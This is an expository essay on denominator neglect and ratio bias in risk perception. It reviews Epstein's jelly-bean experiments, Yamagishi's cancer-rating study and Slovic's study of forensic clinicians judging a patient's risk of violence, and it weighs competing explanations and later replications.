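# Yamagishi's "1,286 out of 10,000" study and Kahneman's account of denominator neglect

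## What denominator neglect is, and the urn experiments behind the idea

Denominator neglect is the mistake of giving too much weight to the numerator of a ratio, such as the 20 in "20 of 100", and too little to the denominator, the 100. Two studies of risk have become the standard illustrations. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi reported that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor reported that forensic clinicians were about twice as likely to refuse a patient's discharge when the risk of violence was given as "20 out of every 100 patients" as when it was given as "a 20% chance". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described both results as denominator neglect in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

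The first response is puzzling because people gave the higher rating to the smaller risk, since 1,286 of 10,000 is 12.86%, little more than half of 24.14%. The second is puzzling because the two phrases describe the same risk.

### Jelly beans for money

Much of the laboratory evidence for denominator neglect comes from experiments with jelly beans. Seymour Epstein, a personality psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, ran them with Kirkpatrick in 1992 and with Denes-Raj in 1994.

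In the first round, people could win money by drawing a red bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held 10 beans, 1 of them red, and the large bowl held 100, 10 of them red, so the chance of winning was 10% with either. Anyone who wanted to choose the bowl had to pay a dime for that trial; otherwise the experimenters picked one at random. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, give the prize as $8, which would make a free draw from either bowl worth 80 cents on average and a paid one 70. Yet most people preferred the large bowl, and a considerable proportion of them paid for it, according to Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*. Several remarked, without prompting, that they felt foolish paying to choose between equal odds. They said they knew better but felt they had a better chance with more red beans in the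 bowl.

The money seems to have mattered. When Kirkpatrick and Epstein gave people the same problem as a written story with nothing to win, the vast majority said they had no preference and would not pay a cent to choose. But they said most other people would choose the large bowl.

Equal odds are a weak test, since a person who picks the large bowl for free loses nothing. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, therefore gave the large bowl worse odds. The small bowl always held 1 red bean in 10, while the large one held between 5 and 9 in 100, and drawing a red bean won $1. When the large bowl held 9 red beans, 61% of people chose it, and at 7 red beans 40% still did. Even at 5, with half the small bowl's odds, between 20% and 30% chose it. On other trials a red bean cost the player $1, and the results were similar but less extreme. Those trials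 are closer to the cancer and discharge studies, where the outcome being counted is also something to avoid.

In interviews afterwards, many who had chosen the worse bowl described a conflict between the odds they knew to be better and the bowl with more winners. Among those who had chosen the better bowl, some could not imagine why anyone would do otherwise, while others said they had had to resist the temptation. Ignorance of the arithmetic therefore cannot fully explain the error, although skill with numbers does seem to help. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, found that more numerate people were less prone to the error.

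Epstein's group called the pattern the "ratio-bias phenomenon". Most later writers call it *ratio bias*, the observed tendency to judge a chance as larger when it is written with larger numbers, such as 10 in 100 instead of 1 in 10.

### How large the bias is

The 61% and the 40% shouldn't be read as the share of people with the bias, because the small bowl was the right answer in every unequal choice, and a person choosing at random would have looked biased half the time. Dale and colleagues added choices in which the large urn was the better bet. Their students each made 300 choices on a computer between an urn of 10 marbles and an urn of 100. The small urn held 1 to 4 red marbles, and the large urn held ten times that number, plus or minus 1, 2 or 3.

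When the small urn had the better odds, students picked it 59.0% of the time. When the large urn had the better odds, they picked it 75.5% of the time. The error rates were therefore 41% and 24.5%, and the gap between them is the evidence for a real bias. But students made the 24.5% of errors even though the bias favoured the right answer, so the raw error rates don't measure the bias alone. As a rough correction, if ordinary error is equally common in both directions, and the bias adds as much to it on one side as it removes on the other, ordinary error is about 33% and the bias about 8 percentage points. Dale and colleagues themselves conclude only that earlier studies may have overstated the effect if they attributed every error to bias.

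Three hundred rounds of clicking, in which perfect play earned at most about 30 cents more than guessing, could easily bore participants, so the error rate may well be lower in a single draw for a dollar. When Dale and colleagues compared the same students with and without small payments, the payments made them more accurate but did not shrink the bias.

Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012) made a harsher criticism, about wording, in *A methodological approach to ratio bias*. They re-examined written scenarios from 1995 in which people compared two lotteries with identical odds. The scenarios included a sentence saying that although readers knew the proportions were the same, they might feel that a win was less likely in one lottery than in the other, which is close to an instruction to feel that way. When the sentence was included, 45% of students who gave their own view before the draw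 correctly answered that the lotteries were equal, compared with 87% in a group that read the text without it. In their last experiment, adding a "no preference" option made the bias disappear.

This undermines the written scenarios and any claim that the bias appears wherever people meet a ratio. It is less of a problem for the experiments with real beans. In the 1992 experiment, people could express indifference by keeping their dime, but many gave it up. In the 1994 experiment, "no preference" would have been a wrong answer because one bowl had better odds.

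### Epstein's two modes of thinking

Epstein predicted the effect from cognitive-experiential self-theory, a general theory of personality he had been working on for two decades. According to the theory, people are always thinking in two ways at once, and each influences the other. *Experiential* thinking is fast, automatic and tied to emotion, and it works through concrete images, stories and associations from past experience. *Rational* thinking is slower and deliberate, and it works through logic and abstract symbols, including numbers.

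People can see ten red beans in a bowl, but a ratio such as one tenth is an abstraction. Epstein reasoned that experiential thinking would respond more to absolute numbers than to ratios and that rational thinking would do the reverse, so the two should conflict when people choose between more winning beans and better odds. This fits well with the players' reports that they knew one thing and felt another.

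Epstein also argued that the written story produced no effect because people like to appear rational, and with no money at stake, nothing engages the experiential side strongly enough to overcome that. This explanation is plausible but convenient, because it lets the theory account for the bias both when it appears and when it does not. Response times offer a more independent check. If an intuitive answer and a calculated one compete, removing the conflict from a question should change how long people take to answer it. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, tested this on several classic problems, including ratio bias. The response times matched the two-process prediction for a set of short trick questions, but the evidence was mixed for the biases in judging probability.

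### From ratio bias to denominator neglect

Denominator neglect is a proposed explanation for ratio bias, which is a pattern in people's behavior. The proposal is that people focus on the numerator and pay too little attention to the denominator. Writers often use the two names interchangeably, which obscures the possibility that people could show ratio bias for some other reason.

The fullest account of the mechanism comes from Valerie Reyna, who developed fuzzy-trace theory with Charles Brainerd. The theory holds that people remember and reason mainly from the rough meaning, or "gist", of what they have read. In *How People Make Decisions That Involve Risk* (2004), Reyna attributes denominator neglect to overlapping classes. The people harmed by a vaccine are also among the people vaccinated, and it is hard to think separately about a group and the larger group that contains it. Children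 shown pictures of 7 cows and 3 horses insist that there are more cows than animals. Adults get this right, but Reyna holds that they make the same kind of mistake about risk. For example, they remember the news that 17 people had heart problems after smallpox vaccination, but not that roughly 25,000 people were vaccinated.

Reyna's and Epstein's accounts agree about rare events but differ about likely ones. On Reyna's account, people overlook the denominator, so 90 winning tickets in 100 should still look better than 9 in 10. Epstein's theory, as Passerini and colleagues describe it, adds that people grasp small numbers more easily than large ones. At low odds, this makes the small urn less attractive, because "1 in 10" is plainly a poor chance. At high odds, it makes the small urn more attractive, because "9 in 10" is plainly a good chance, and so it counteracts the neglect of the denominator.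 On this view, the bias should fade as the odds improve. Dale and colleagues found no change in accuracy between base odds of 10% and 40%, but that range doesn't include the likely events on which the theories disagree.

Slovic calls the process "imaging the numerator". In his account, a reader pictures the winning beans, or the violent patients, and the picture brings a feeling that influences the judgment. This is closer to Epstein's explanation than to Reyna's, which attributes the effect to a slip in mental bookkeeping.

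It is hard to establish who coined the term "denominator neglect." Kahneman credits Slovic, but Reyna used the exact term in 2004, seven years before Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and traced the effect to a 1991 article on the trouble children and adults have with nested classes. Reyna and Brainerd then used the term in the title of a 2008 paper. Most general readers probably first met it in Kahneman's book. In that book's version of the experiment, the urn of 100 marbles has 8 red ones, and about 30% to 40% of students choose that urn, according to LitCharts' study guide to the book.

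Despite the name, people sometimes give the denominator too much weight. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, asked students to imagine eating at a restaurant where everyone present had been exposed to harmful bacteria, and told them each person's chance of serious illness, either 1% or 20%. The students felt safer when more people had been exposed (a larger denominator), though the stated chance was the same. In a lottery version, the effect disappeared when the text also gave the number of people who would be selected. When a health scenario gave the number who would fall ill but left out the total, the effect reversed. Price and Matthews conclude that people overweight whichever number stands out. In most statements about risk, that is the numerator.

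### Two comparisons that look alike

The cancer ratings and the discharge decisions seem to make the same point, and Kahneman treats them together. They rest on different comparisons.

A statement such as "20 of every 100 patients" gives a risk in *frequency format*, as a count of cases, while "a 20% chance" gives it in *probability format*, as the chance in a single case. Yamagishi's two cancer statements are both counts, but the size of the numbers differs, as it does with the jelly-bean bowls. Denominator neglect explains the result directly here, because if the totals are ignored, 1,286 is more than 24.14, just as 9 red beans are more than 1.

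Ignoring the total doesn't explain the clinicians' answers in the same way. Without the "100" in one statement and the percent sign in the other, both contain the number 20, so denominator neglect alone gives no reason to answer differently when a chance is reworded as a count. Another explanation is needed, and Slovic's is the obvious candidate. On his account, "20 of every 100 patients" makes people picture twenty patients doing harm, while "a 20% chance" brings nobody in particular to mind. Reyna's version doesn't help here, since Reyna maintains that denominator neglect occurs with both probabilities and frequencies. Good evidence that bigger numbers have an effect is therefore not automatically evidence that counts affect people differently from chances, or vice versa.

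### Who sees which version

Experiments of this kind also differ in whether the same person sees both versions. In a *between-subjects* design, each group judges one version and the researchers compare the groups. In a *within-subjects* design, each person judges both. A 1989 study by Miller, Turnbull and McFarland, which Passerini and colleagues describe, used a between-subjects design. Participants read about a child who loves chocolate-chip cookies, takes a cookie from a jar, supposedly without looking, and gets chocolate chip. Some read that the jar held 1 chocolate-chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones, and others that it held 10 and 190. The chance of drawing chocolate chip was 1 in 20 in both versions, but readers of the first were more suspicious that the child had peeked.

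A within-subjects design compares each person only with themselves, so it cancels out the tendency of some people to give high ratings to everything. But participants who see both jars may work out that they are equivalent and answer accordingly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who gave each participant two versions of the same problem, were concerned about this, so they changed the story and the numbers and put at least three other questions between the two versions. A between-subjects design avoids this problem, but it can't show that any one person contradicted themselves.

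Yamagishi's experiment was within-subjects, as Passerini and colleagues note, so the same people rated both 1,286 deaths in 10,000 and 24.14 in 100. Those who rated the first as the greater risk therefore had a chance to notice that it was the smaller one.

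## Yamagishi's 1997 experiment and later tests of it

Participants had little chance to notice the contradiction. Price and Matthews point out that Yamagishi's questionnaire stated the total, 100 people or 10,000, only once, in the opening instructions. Each questionnaire must therefore have used a single total, so nobody read "1,286 of 10,000" directly beside "24.14 of 100". To notice the contradiction, participants had to remember a figure from another questionnaire.

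Participants read death rates for eleven well-known causes of death and rated the risk of each from 0 ("no risk at all") to 25 ("highest possible risk"). According to Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Yamagishi varied both the rate and the total, so there were four versions of the cancer statistic: 12.86 or 24.14 deaths out of 100, and 1,286 or 2,414 deaths out of 10,000. Ratings were consistently higher with the total of 10,000, whatever the rate. Every version gave a count of deaths, although the title of Yamagishi's paper, *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, could suggest that people had misjudged two percentages.

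Yamagishi's study used cancer, but some retellings, including Kahneman's, describe an unnamed disease. The difference matters because people already have views about cancer, which should make the format affect their ratings less than it would for an unnamed disease. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, found something like this with 700 people in the UK. Participants given only a number rated "120 in 1000" as a higher risk of death than "12%", but the gap mostly disappeared among those who also read a description of the patient's age and health. Yamagishi found an effect of format even with cancer.

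### Where the cancer figures came from

The two rates look like averages of people's guesses, since they can't both be right for the same disease and "24.14 people" isn't a whole number. A companion paper, *Upward versus Downward Anchoring in Frequency Judgments of Social Facts* (Yamagishi, 1997), suggests how they could have arisen. Yamagishi asked people how often various things happen, either "out of 100" or "out of 10,000", and divided the second set of answers by 100 to compare them. The guesses out of 100 were proportionally higher for rare events and lower for common ones. Yamagishi proposed that people start near the bottom of the range for rare events and near the top for common ones, and don't move far enough from there.

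If 24.14 out of 100 and 1,286 out of 10,000 were people's average guesses, they would fit the pattern for rare events exactly. This origin is an inference from the numbers, but if it is right, the two figures express much the same belief about cancer on different scales. The reversal would then be less mysterious, because people would have seen the two statements as similar to begin with.

Later studies have also found the guessing effect. Freeman and colleagues asked people in a survey of 2,500 to estimate the chance that each of five described individuals would die if they caught COVID-19. Estimates were highest when given as percentages, lower when given out of 100, and lowest when given out of 1,000. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) found a weaker effect, with answers given as frequencies lower than those given as percentages in some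 cases.

Freeman and colleagues suggest that each additional person "out of 100" increases the sense of risk more than an additional percentage point does, so people give a lower number to express the same belief. The same reasoning connects Yamagishi's two papers. If people give too low a number when estimating a risk out of 10,000, they should overestimate the risk when they read a number in that format.

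### How little neglect it takes

People didn't have to ignore the 10,000 completely, as the term "denominator neglect" suggests, to judge 1,286 out of 10,000 the greater risk. That risk was 0.53 times the one it was compared with, but its numerator was about 53 times as large, so giving the denominator too little weight could have been enough to produce the error.

A simple formula shows how much. Suppose that felt risk equals the numerator divided by the denominator raised to a power *k*:

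felt risk = numerator ÷ denominator^*k*

People correct fully for the total when *k* is 1 and ignore it when *k* is 0. The larger total is 100 times the smaller one, so "1,286 of 10,000" feels riskier whenever 100^*k* is less than 53, or *k* is below about 0.86. For example, a reader who treats 10,000 as only 50 times as large as 100 will put the two risks in the wrong order.

On the same scale, a bowl with 9 red beans in 100 looks better than one with 1 in 10 if *k* is below about 0.95. The threshold is about 0.90 for 8 red beans in 100, 0.85 for 7 and 0.70 for 5. The amount of neglect needed in the cancer comparison therefore falls between the amounts needed for 7 and 8 red beans, and at 7 beans 40% of players took the worse bet. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that people's feelings follow it. But it makes Yamagishi's result look less extreme than it sounds, because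 under the formula a modest failure to correct for the denominator is enough to produce it.

### Anchoring or imagery

Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2006) report in *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon* that Yamagishi proposed two causes. One is anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a number they are given and adjust it too little. The other is base-rate neglect, in which people tend to disregard background information about the population. Together, they mean that readers start from 1,286 deaths and adjust too little for the population of 10,000.

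Slovic's imagery account, in which readers picture the dead, predicts the same ratings, so the ratings alone don't show whether imagery or anchoring is responsible. The companion study supports anchoring, because people asked for a number make the matching error even though they have no count of victims to picture. Also, 1,286 deaths may not be easier to picture than 24, since a small group is, if anything, easier to imagine than a crowd.

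If the effect works through feeling, worry should rise along with judged risk. Freeman and colleagues showed people a 12% risk of death on a scale. Those who saw it as "120 out of 1000" rated the risk 43 out of 100 on average, against 36 for those who saw the percentage. They also worried slightly more (4.32 against 4.06 on a 7-point scale), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. This is only weak evidence against the imagery account, because a difference that narrowly misses significance may still be real.

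The imagery account fits Yamagishi's materials particularly well because only the versions out of 100 used decimals, and nobody can picture 0.14 of a person. Readers may take a fraction of a death as an abstract average and "1,286 people" as real victims. Later experiments with whole numbers found the same kind of effect, so the decimals can't fully explain it, but they may have made the cancer result larger.

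A bigger count also seems to increase fear only up to a point. In four experiments in the 2012 paper *The Risks We Dread*, separate groups read that a disaster or disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. Fear rose between 10 and 100 deaths, but not between 100 and 1,000. Yamagishi's two counts, 24 and 1,286, lie on either side of 100. Simple anchoring on the number doesn't explain why the effect would stop there, so neither explanation accounts for all the findings.

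### Accepting a risk of death

Pinto-Prades and colleagues tested whether the size of the total changes decisions as well as ratings. They used the standard gamble, a method from health economics for measuring how bad an illness is. People choose between living with a chronic condition and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. The researchers vary the odds until people have no preference between the two options. The more risk people will accept, the worse they must think the condition is.

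Some participants saw the risk as deaths out of 100 and others as deaths out of 1,000. To protect them from the bias, the researchers showed survivors as well as deaths, added visual aids that displayed the whole group, and reached the final figure through a series of choices so that nobody had to settle on one number. People still accepted a lower risk when they saw it out of 1,000. In Bonner and Newell's example, participants would take a treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death when the risk was shown out of 100, but only up to 17.6% when it was shown out of 1,000.

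Those figures allow a rough estimate of *k*. With full correction, a group that accepts 37.1 deaths in 100 should accept 371 in 1,000. With no correction, it should still accept only about 37. The actual answer was 176, which gives a *k* of about 0.68. This is well below 0.86, the value under which the cancer ratings reverse. But the estimate comes from separate groups and a single treatment, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant of human psychology.

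In the simplest version of the standard gamble, the value of life with the condition is 1 minus the highest acceptable risk of death, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Answers of 37.1% and 17.6% would give values of 0.63 and 0.82. Health services use such values to decide which treatments are worth their cost, so the choice of 100 or 1,000 as the denominator could substantially change a value used in those decisions.

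### Deaths per day and deaths per year

Bonner and Newell stayed closer to Yamagishi's method, with eleven causes of death and the same 0-to-25 scale, but used time as the denominator. Forty-eight students in Sydney rated each risk twice, about a week apart and in either order, once as deaths per day ("100 people die every day from cancer") and once as deaths per year (36,500 for cancer).

The experiment tested two competing theories. Ratio bias predicts higher ratings for the yearly figure because the number is larger. *Construal level theory*, which concerns how distance in time affects thinking, predicts higher ratings for the daily figure because "every day" makes a threat feel close and concrete. An earlier experiment had supported the second prediction, but its statements gave readers no count, saying only that "a significant number of people" die.

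With actual numbers, the average rating was 14.53 for deaths per year and 13.23 for deaths per day, and the yearly rating was higher for all eleven causes. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017), but small given that the yearly numbers were 365 times the daily ones. In the daily format, students rated cancer (100 deaths) 9.5 points higher than AIDS (1 death). At 9.5 points per hundredfold increase, students who ignored the time period altogether should have rated the yearly figures about 12 points higher, if the scale had room. The actual difference was 1.3 points, which implies a *k* of about 0.9.

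This much neglect would not reverse Yamagishi's comparison. The estimate is crude, since students knew things about AIDS and cancer besides the death tolls. They also saw all eleven causes on one page in one format, which encourages people to rate each cause against the others and could hide some of the neglect. Still, the gap between 0.68 and 0.9 is wide, and Yamagishi's threshold falls inside it. Whether people in a new experiment would reverse the order of the two cancer risks probably depends on the details of the task.

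The students also differed in ways the average does not show. Of the 48, 30 rated the yearly figures higher and 18 rated the daily ones higher. Strong individual differences in both directions were more common than chance would produce. Bonner and Newell suggest that less numerate people may have responded to the word "day" and overlooked the number.

Hirota (2014), in *Risk perceptions of death rates from hazards*, compared death rates expressed by time with rates expressed by population. Participants found the hazards described by time more frequent and more frightening, and a difference remained when Hirota controlled the numbers to rule out anchoring. Some of what Bonner and Newell observed may therefore be specific to how people think about days and years, and their results support Yamagishi's only indirectly.

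### When the total keeps changing

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Yamagishi's finding comes from Price and Matthews. Their restaurant scenario tested the *group-diffusion effect*, which the psychologist Yamaguchi (not Yamagishi) had reported in 1998 and attributed to a feeling of safety in numbers. Price and Matthews doubted that explanation because their students also thought they were less likely to *win* $50 when more people were in the draw, and safety is irrelevant to winning a lottery.

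The effect disappeared when students saw both numbers, both in the lottery and with health threats. Yamagishi's participants also had both numbers, so it seems they should have shown no bias either.

Price and Matthews think the layout explains the difference. Yamagishi's participants saw a new number of deaths for each cause, but the total was given earlier, in the instructions, and they may have stopped thinking about it by the time they made their ratings. If so, some of the apparent neglect is forgetting. Evidence from graphs supports this explanation. As Price and Matthews recount, Stone and colleagues found that a bar chart of gum-disease cases had a large effect on what people would pay for a safer toothpaste. The effect was much smaller when the chart also showed everyone who used the product.

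The experiments also differ in whether the total changed between items. Price and Matthews varied it, using 10, 100 or 1,000, which makes it hard to overlook. Yamagishi kept it fixed throughout a questionnaire, and Bonner and Newell did the same with the time period. A number that never changes is easy to ignore, so the cancer result would apply best to a format such as a table of risks "per 10,000", where the reader sees the total once at the top, and less well to a single sentence that contains both numbers.

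The objection that Passerini and colleagues raised about the missing "no preference" option does not apply to Yamagishi's result. Yamagishi's participants never had to choose between two options, and they could give two statements the same rating.

### Percentages, counts and "1 in x"

Freeman and colleagues' COVID-19 study is the largest test of how the format changes judged risk. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine receiving an estimate of their own risk of dying if infected. Each person saw five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, all in the same format, and rated each one by moving a slider between "very low risk" and "very high risk". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 0 to 100.

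| Format | How a 5% risk appears | Average rating compared with percentages, for risks of 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | (baseline) |
| "x in 100" | 5 in 100 | about 10 points higher |
| "x in 1000" | 50 in 1000 | about 13 points higher |
| "1 in x" | 1 in 20 | about 30 points higher |

The comparison between "x in 100" and "x in 1000" is the closest to Yamagishi's, because only the size of the numbers changes. The larger numbers raised ratings by only about 3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant at two of the five risk levels. Changing "5%" to "5 in 100" had a much larger effect, which a larger numerator cannot explain because the number 5 stays the same.

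The "1 in x" format is a bigger problem. Its numerator is always 1, the smallest in the table, so people who attend mainly to the numerator should have rated it lowest, but they rated it highest by a wide margin. This seems to be partly because people compared each risk with the other items. A 1% risk reads "1 in 100" in two of the formats, yet people rated it very differently depending on which set it belonged to. The difference vanished among people who saw that risk first and had nothing to compare it with. Such ratings evidently depend on the rest of the questionnaire as well as on the statement itself, which is a reason to be cautious about Yamagishi's ratings too.

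No direct replication of Yamagishi's rating task seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but new studies have found related effects. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, again found that a significant share chose the worse option in a denominator-neglect problem. The closest recent experiment on risk ratings is *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (January 2026), in which people read about the side effects of medicines. In three of four scenarios, they thought side effects were more likely when the risk was given as a frequency than as a percentage. However, two of the medicines had stated risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, and the answer scale accepted only whole percentages, so participants could not give the correct answer for either.

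## The study of clinicians judging the risk of violence

Yamagishi's participants only had to rate a risk, but forensic psychologists and psychiatrists also have to act on one when they advise hospitals and courts on whether a patient is likely to hurt someone. In the United States, that advice can determine whether the patient goes home. In 1969 California began to allow involuntary admission for people who were mentally disordered and "dangerous to self or others". Most states adopted the word "dangerous", according to Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, while others referred to a "likelihood" of "serious harm". One influential court decision used the phrase "high probability of substantial injury", which, like the other phrases, contains no number.

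Clinicians can also be liable for their patients' violence, as *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2020) notes. According to *Risky Business*, violence by a released patient may lead to a lawsuit and to bad publicity for the institution and the clinician. The opposite mistake is harder to see, because nobody finds out that a detained patient would have harmed no one. Clinicians therefore have reasons for caution before they read any estimate of risk.

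### Estimates that depended on the answer scale

The research began with clinicians' own probability estimates. Slovic and Monahan wrote short descriptions of mental patients that varied in eight respects, including past assaults, anger and delusions. At a symposium at the University of Virginia, 137 forensic clinicians, with an average of 12 years in practice, read eight descriptions each. For each one, they circled the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years. They then answered yes or no to whether the patient was dangerous and whether they would use coercion if the patient refused to enter the hospital.

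Seventy of the clinicians used a coarse scale, which ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The other 67 used a fine scale, which added options such as 1%, 2% and 5% at the low end and put everything above 40% into a single answer. The average estimate was 41% on the coarse scale and 19% on the fine one. The second average is approximate because the researchers had to choose a value for "greater than 40%" and used 70%. Despite the difference in average estimates, both groups called about 33% of the cases dangerous and wanted coercion in about 35%. The order of the eight patients by average estimate was also nearly the same in both groups.

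Slovic and Monahan concluded that the clinicians had treated the options as ranks, with little regard for what the percentages meant. The 20% option was third of 11 on the coarse scale and eighth of 13 on the fine one. Among cases rated exactly 20%, clinicians called 2% dangerous when they used the coarse scale and 53% when they used the fine one. If clinicians have no firm sense of how large a 20% risk is, it is less surprising that rewording it could change their decisions.

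The researchers had first run the experiment on 191 young adults, mostly students, whose average estimates were 44% and 12%. The students also called fewer patients dangerous on the fine scale (30.5%) than on the other (37.0%). The clinicians' yes-or-no judgments varied less between the scales than the students' did, but their probability estimates varied almost as much.

### Real cases, instruction and frequencies

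Slovic and Monahan acknowledged that invented patients might put clinicians at a disadvantage. They also suggested that it might help to teach people about probability, or to ask how many of 100 similar patients would be violent instead of asking for one patient's probability. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor addressed all three points in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (2000).

They gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients and asked how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge. The clinicians also classed each patient as a high, medium or low risk. Harris reanalysed one of the surveys in *Examining Clinician Differences that Influence Ratings of the Probability of Harm* and describes that survey's four cases as one-page discharge summaries from a hospital in the northeastern United States. The summaries covered the patient's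 illness, family and social history, mental state and time in the hospital.

The scale effect appeared again in the first two studies, so the sparse, invented descriptions used in 1995 had not caused it. Neither instruction nor asking for frequencies removed it.

Clinicians gave lower estimates on frequency scales than on probability scales, but at any given estimate, they judged the patient to be a higher risk if the number came from a frequency scale. A clinician who answered "10 out of 100" was thus more concerned than one who answered "10%". This matches what Freeman and colleagues found with COVID-19, where people gave lower numbers in the formats that made a stated risk seem larger. If a clinician estimates 10 in 100 and someone writes it up as 10%, the conversion is correct, but the reader may see less danger than the clinician did.

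### The case of Mr. Jones

In the part of the research that became famous, clinicians read another expert's estimate instead of making their own. The patient was a "Mr. Jones", and different groups read different versions. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, give the wording and the results:

| Risk | Frequency format | Probability format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
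| 10% | "of every 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones, 10 are estimated to commit" violence | "Patients similar to Mr. Jones are estimated to have a 10% chance" of violence | Clinicians labelled Mr. Jones more dangerous after the frequency format |
| 20% | "20 out of every 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones are estimated to" be violent | "patients similar to Mr. Jones are estimated to have a 20% chance" of violence | 41% refused discharge after the frequency format, 21% after the probability format |

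Neither this 2005 review nor later retellings give the number of clinicians in each group, so readers can't calculate the margin of error around the 41% and the 21%. The gap would be statistically significant with a little over 40 people in each group. At least two of the project's surveys drew more than 400 replies, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap unless the researchers divided the clinicians among many versions.

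The clinicians who replied may not be representative of those surveyed. The project's archived data, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013), cover three postal surveys with response rates of 28%, 42.6% and 46.6%. In the survey with the lowest rate, Slovic and colleagues mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. In each survey, more than half of the people approached did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject or more confident in their judgment.

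This affects the percentages more than the comparison between formats. If the versions went out at random, both groups should contain the same kind of volunteer, so the difference between them is fair evidence that the wording had an effect. But 41% is not a reliable estimate of the share of American forensic clinicians who would keep a patient with a 20% risk in the hospital. The clinicians were also deciding about a man described on paper, without a hearing, a bed shortage or a waiting family to consider.

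### Why the count seemed worse than the chance

Both wordings contain the number 20. In the abstract of the 2000 paper, the frequency format has the smaller number, yet clinicians judged "2 out of 10" much riskier than "20%". A reader who responded only to the size of the first number would have judged "20%" riskier.

Slovic attributes the difference to the images each format brings to mind. In follow-up studies, which *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (Peters, 2008) describes as unpublished, he looked at what people pictured. People given a probability of 10% or 20% had fairly benign images of one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while those given a frequency had frightening ones, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone".

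That image has one man in it, not twenty. If it is typical, the frequency format worked by making people imagine an act of violence, and the number of violent patients may have mattered little. The image is also more violent than the text requires, since "an act of violence" could be a punch. The follow-up supports Slovic's account, but it can't show whether the image or the judgment came first. People who have already decided that a patient is dangerous may then imagine something frightening.

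The wording could also have affected the decision without evoking a mental picture. "20 out of every 100 patients" presents the violence as something that will happen and leaves in doubt only which patients will be violent. With "a 20% chance", a reader can hope that nothing will happen. Both statements imply that some patients in a large group will almost certainly be violent. If 100 patients each have an independent 20% chance of violence, the chance that none of them is violent is about 1 in 5 billion. But readers who are given the probability have to work this out for themselves.

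A count may also lead clinicians to treat a decision about one man as a policy for a hundred. A clinician who would take a chance on Mr. Jones might hesitate to adopt a rule that releases twenty violent patients. That would be a reasonable response to the wording, not an arithmetic error. But the opposite rule would detain eighty patients who would have harmed nobody. Thinking in terms of policy therefore favours detention only if clinicians give the twenty more weight than the eighty, and the explanation then depends again on what they pay attention to.

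Another possibility is that a bare percentage leaves readers unsure what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticises statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for this reason. The objection is weaker here because both versions referred to patients similar to Mr. Jones.

Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*, used a version of the vignette that helps to separate these explanations. All participants read a sentence that began "Of every 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones". For half the participants it continued with "10% are estimated" to commit violence, and for the other half with "10 are estimated". Both versions describe a hundred patients and predict violence by some of them, so neither the policy explanation nor the certainty explanation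 predicts a difference. Peters reports that highly numerate people saw about the same risk in both versions, while less numerate people saw a lower risk in the percentage version.

Some of the format effect therefore seems to come from difficulty in converting a percentage into a count. Similarly, in the same research, 33% of less numerate people but only 5% of highly numerate people chose a bowl of jelly beans with 9 winners in 100 over one with 1 in 10. People with professional training can have this difficulty too. Peters cites a study in which 16% of highly educated people wrongly answered simple questions about the size of a risk, such as whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the largest. But the policy explanation could still hold for numerate clinicians, because this version of the vignette removed the contrast between one patient and a hundred.

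The effect of the percent sign may not be reliable either. In *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, Misuraca, Faraci and Scaffidi Abbate (2022) gave nearly the same two sentences to 114 Italian undergraduates, with the patient renamed Mario Rossi. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the risk at 2.66 after the count and 3.26 after the percentage, the reverse of the usual result. Misuraca and colleagues report the difference as significant, but their test statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.06. The study is weak evidence for a reversed effect, but it is some evidence that the usual effect isn't universal. Students may also have read the odd phrase "Of every 100 patients, 10%" in different ways.

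### Whether either format led to better decisions

A clinician who refuses to discharge Mr. Jones isn't necessarily making a mistake. Mr. Jones is fictional, so nobody can check whether he became violent, and the acceptable level of risk is a matter of values. The experiment shows inconsistency, because at least one of the groups was deciding on something other than the size of the risk, but it doesn't show which group decided better. Peters likewise says that neither perception is necessarily more accurate, and that the more useful format depends on whether one thinks people are currently too worried or not worried enough.

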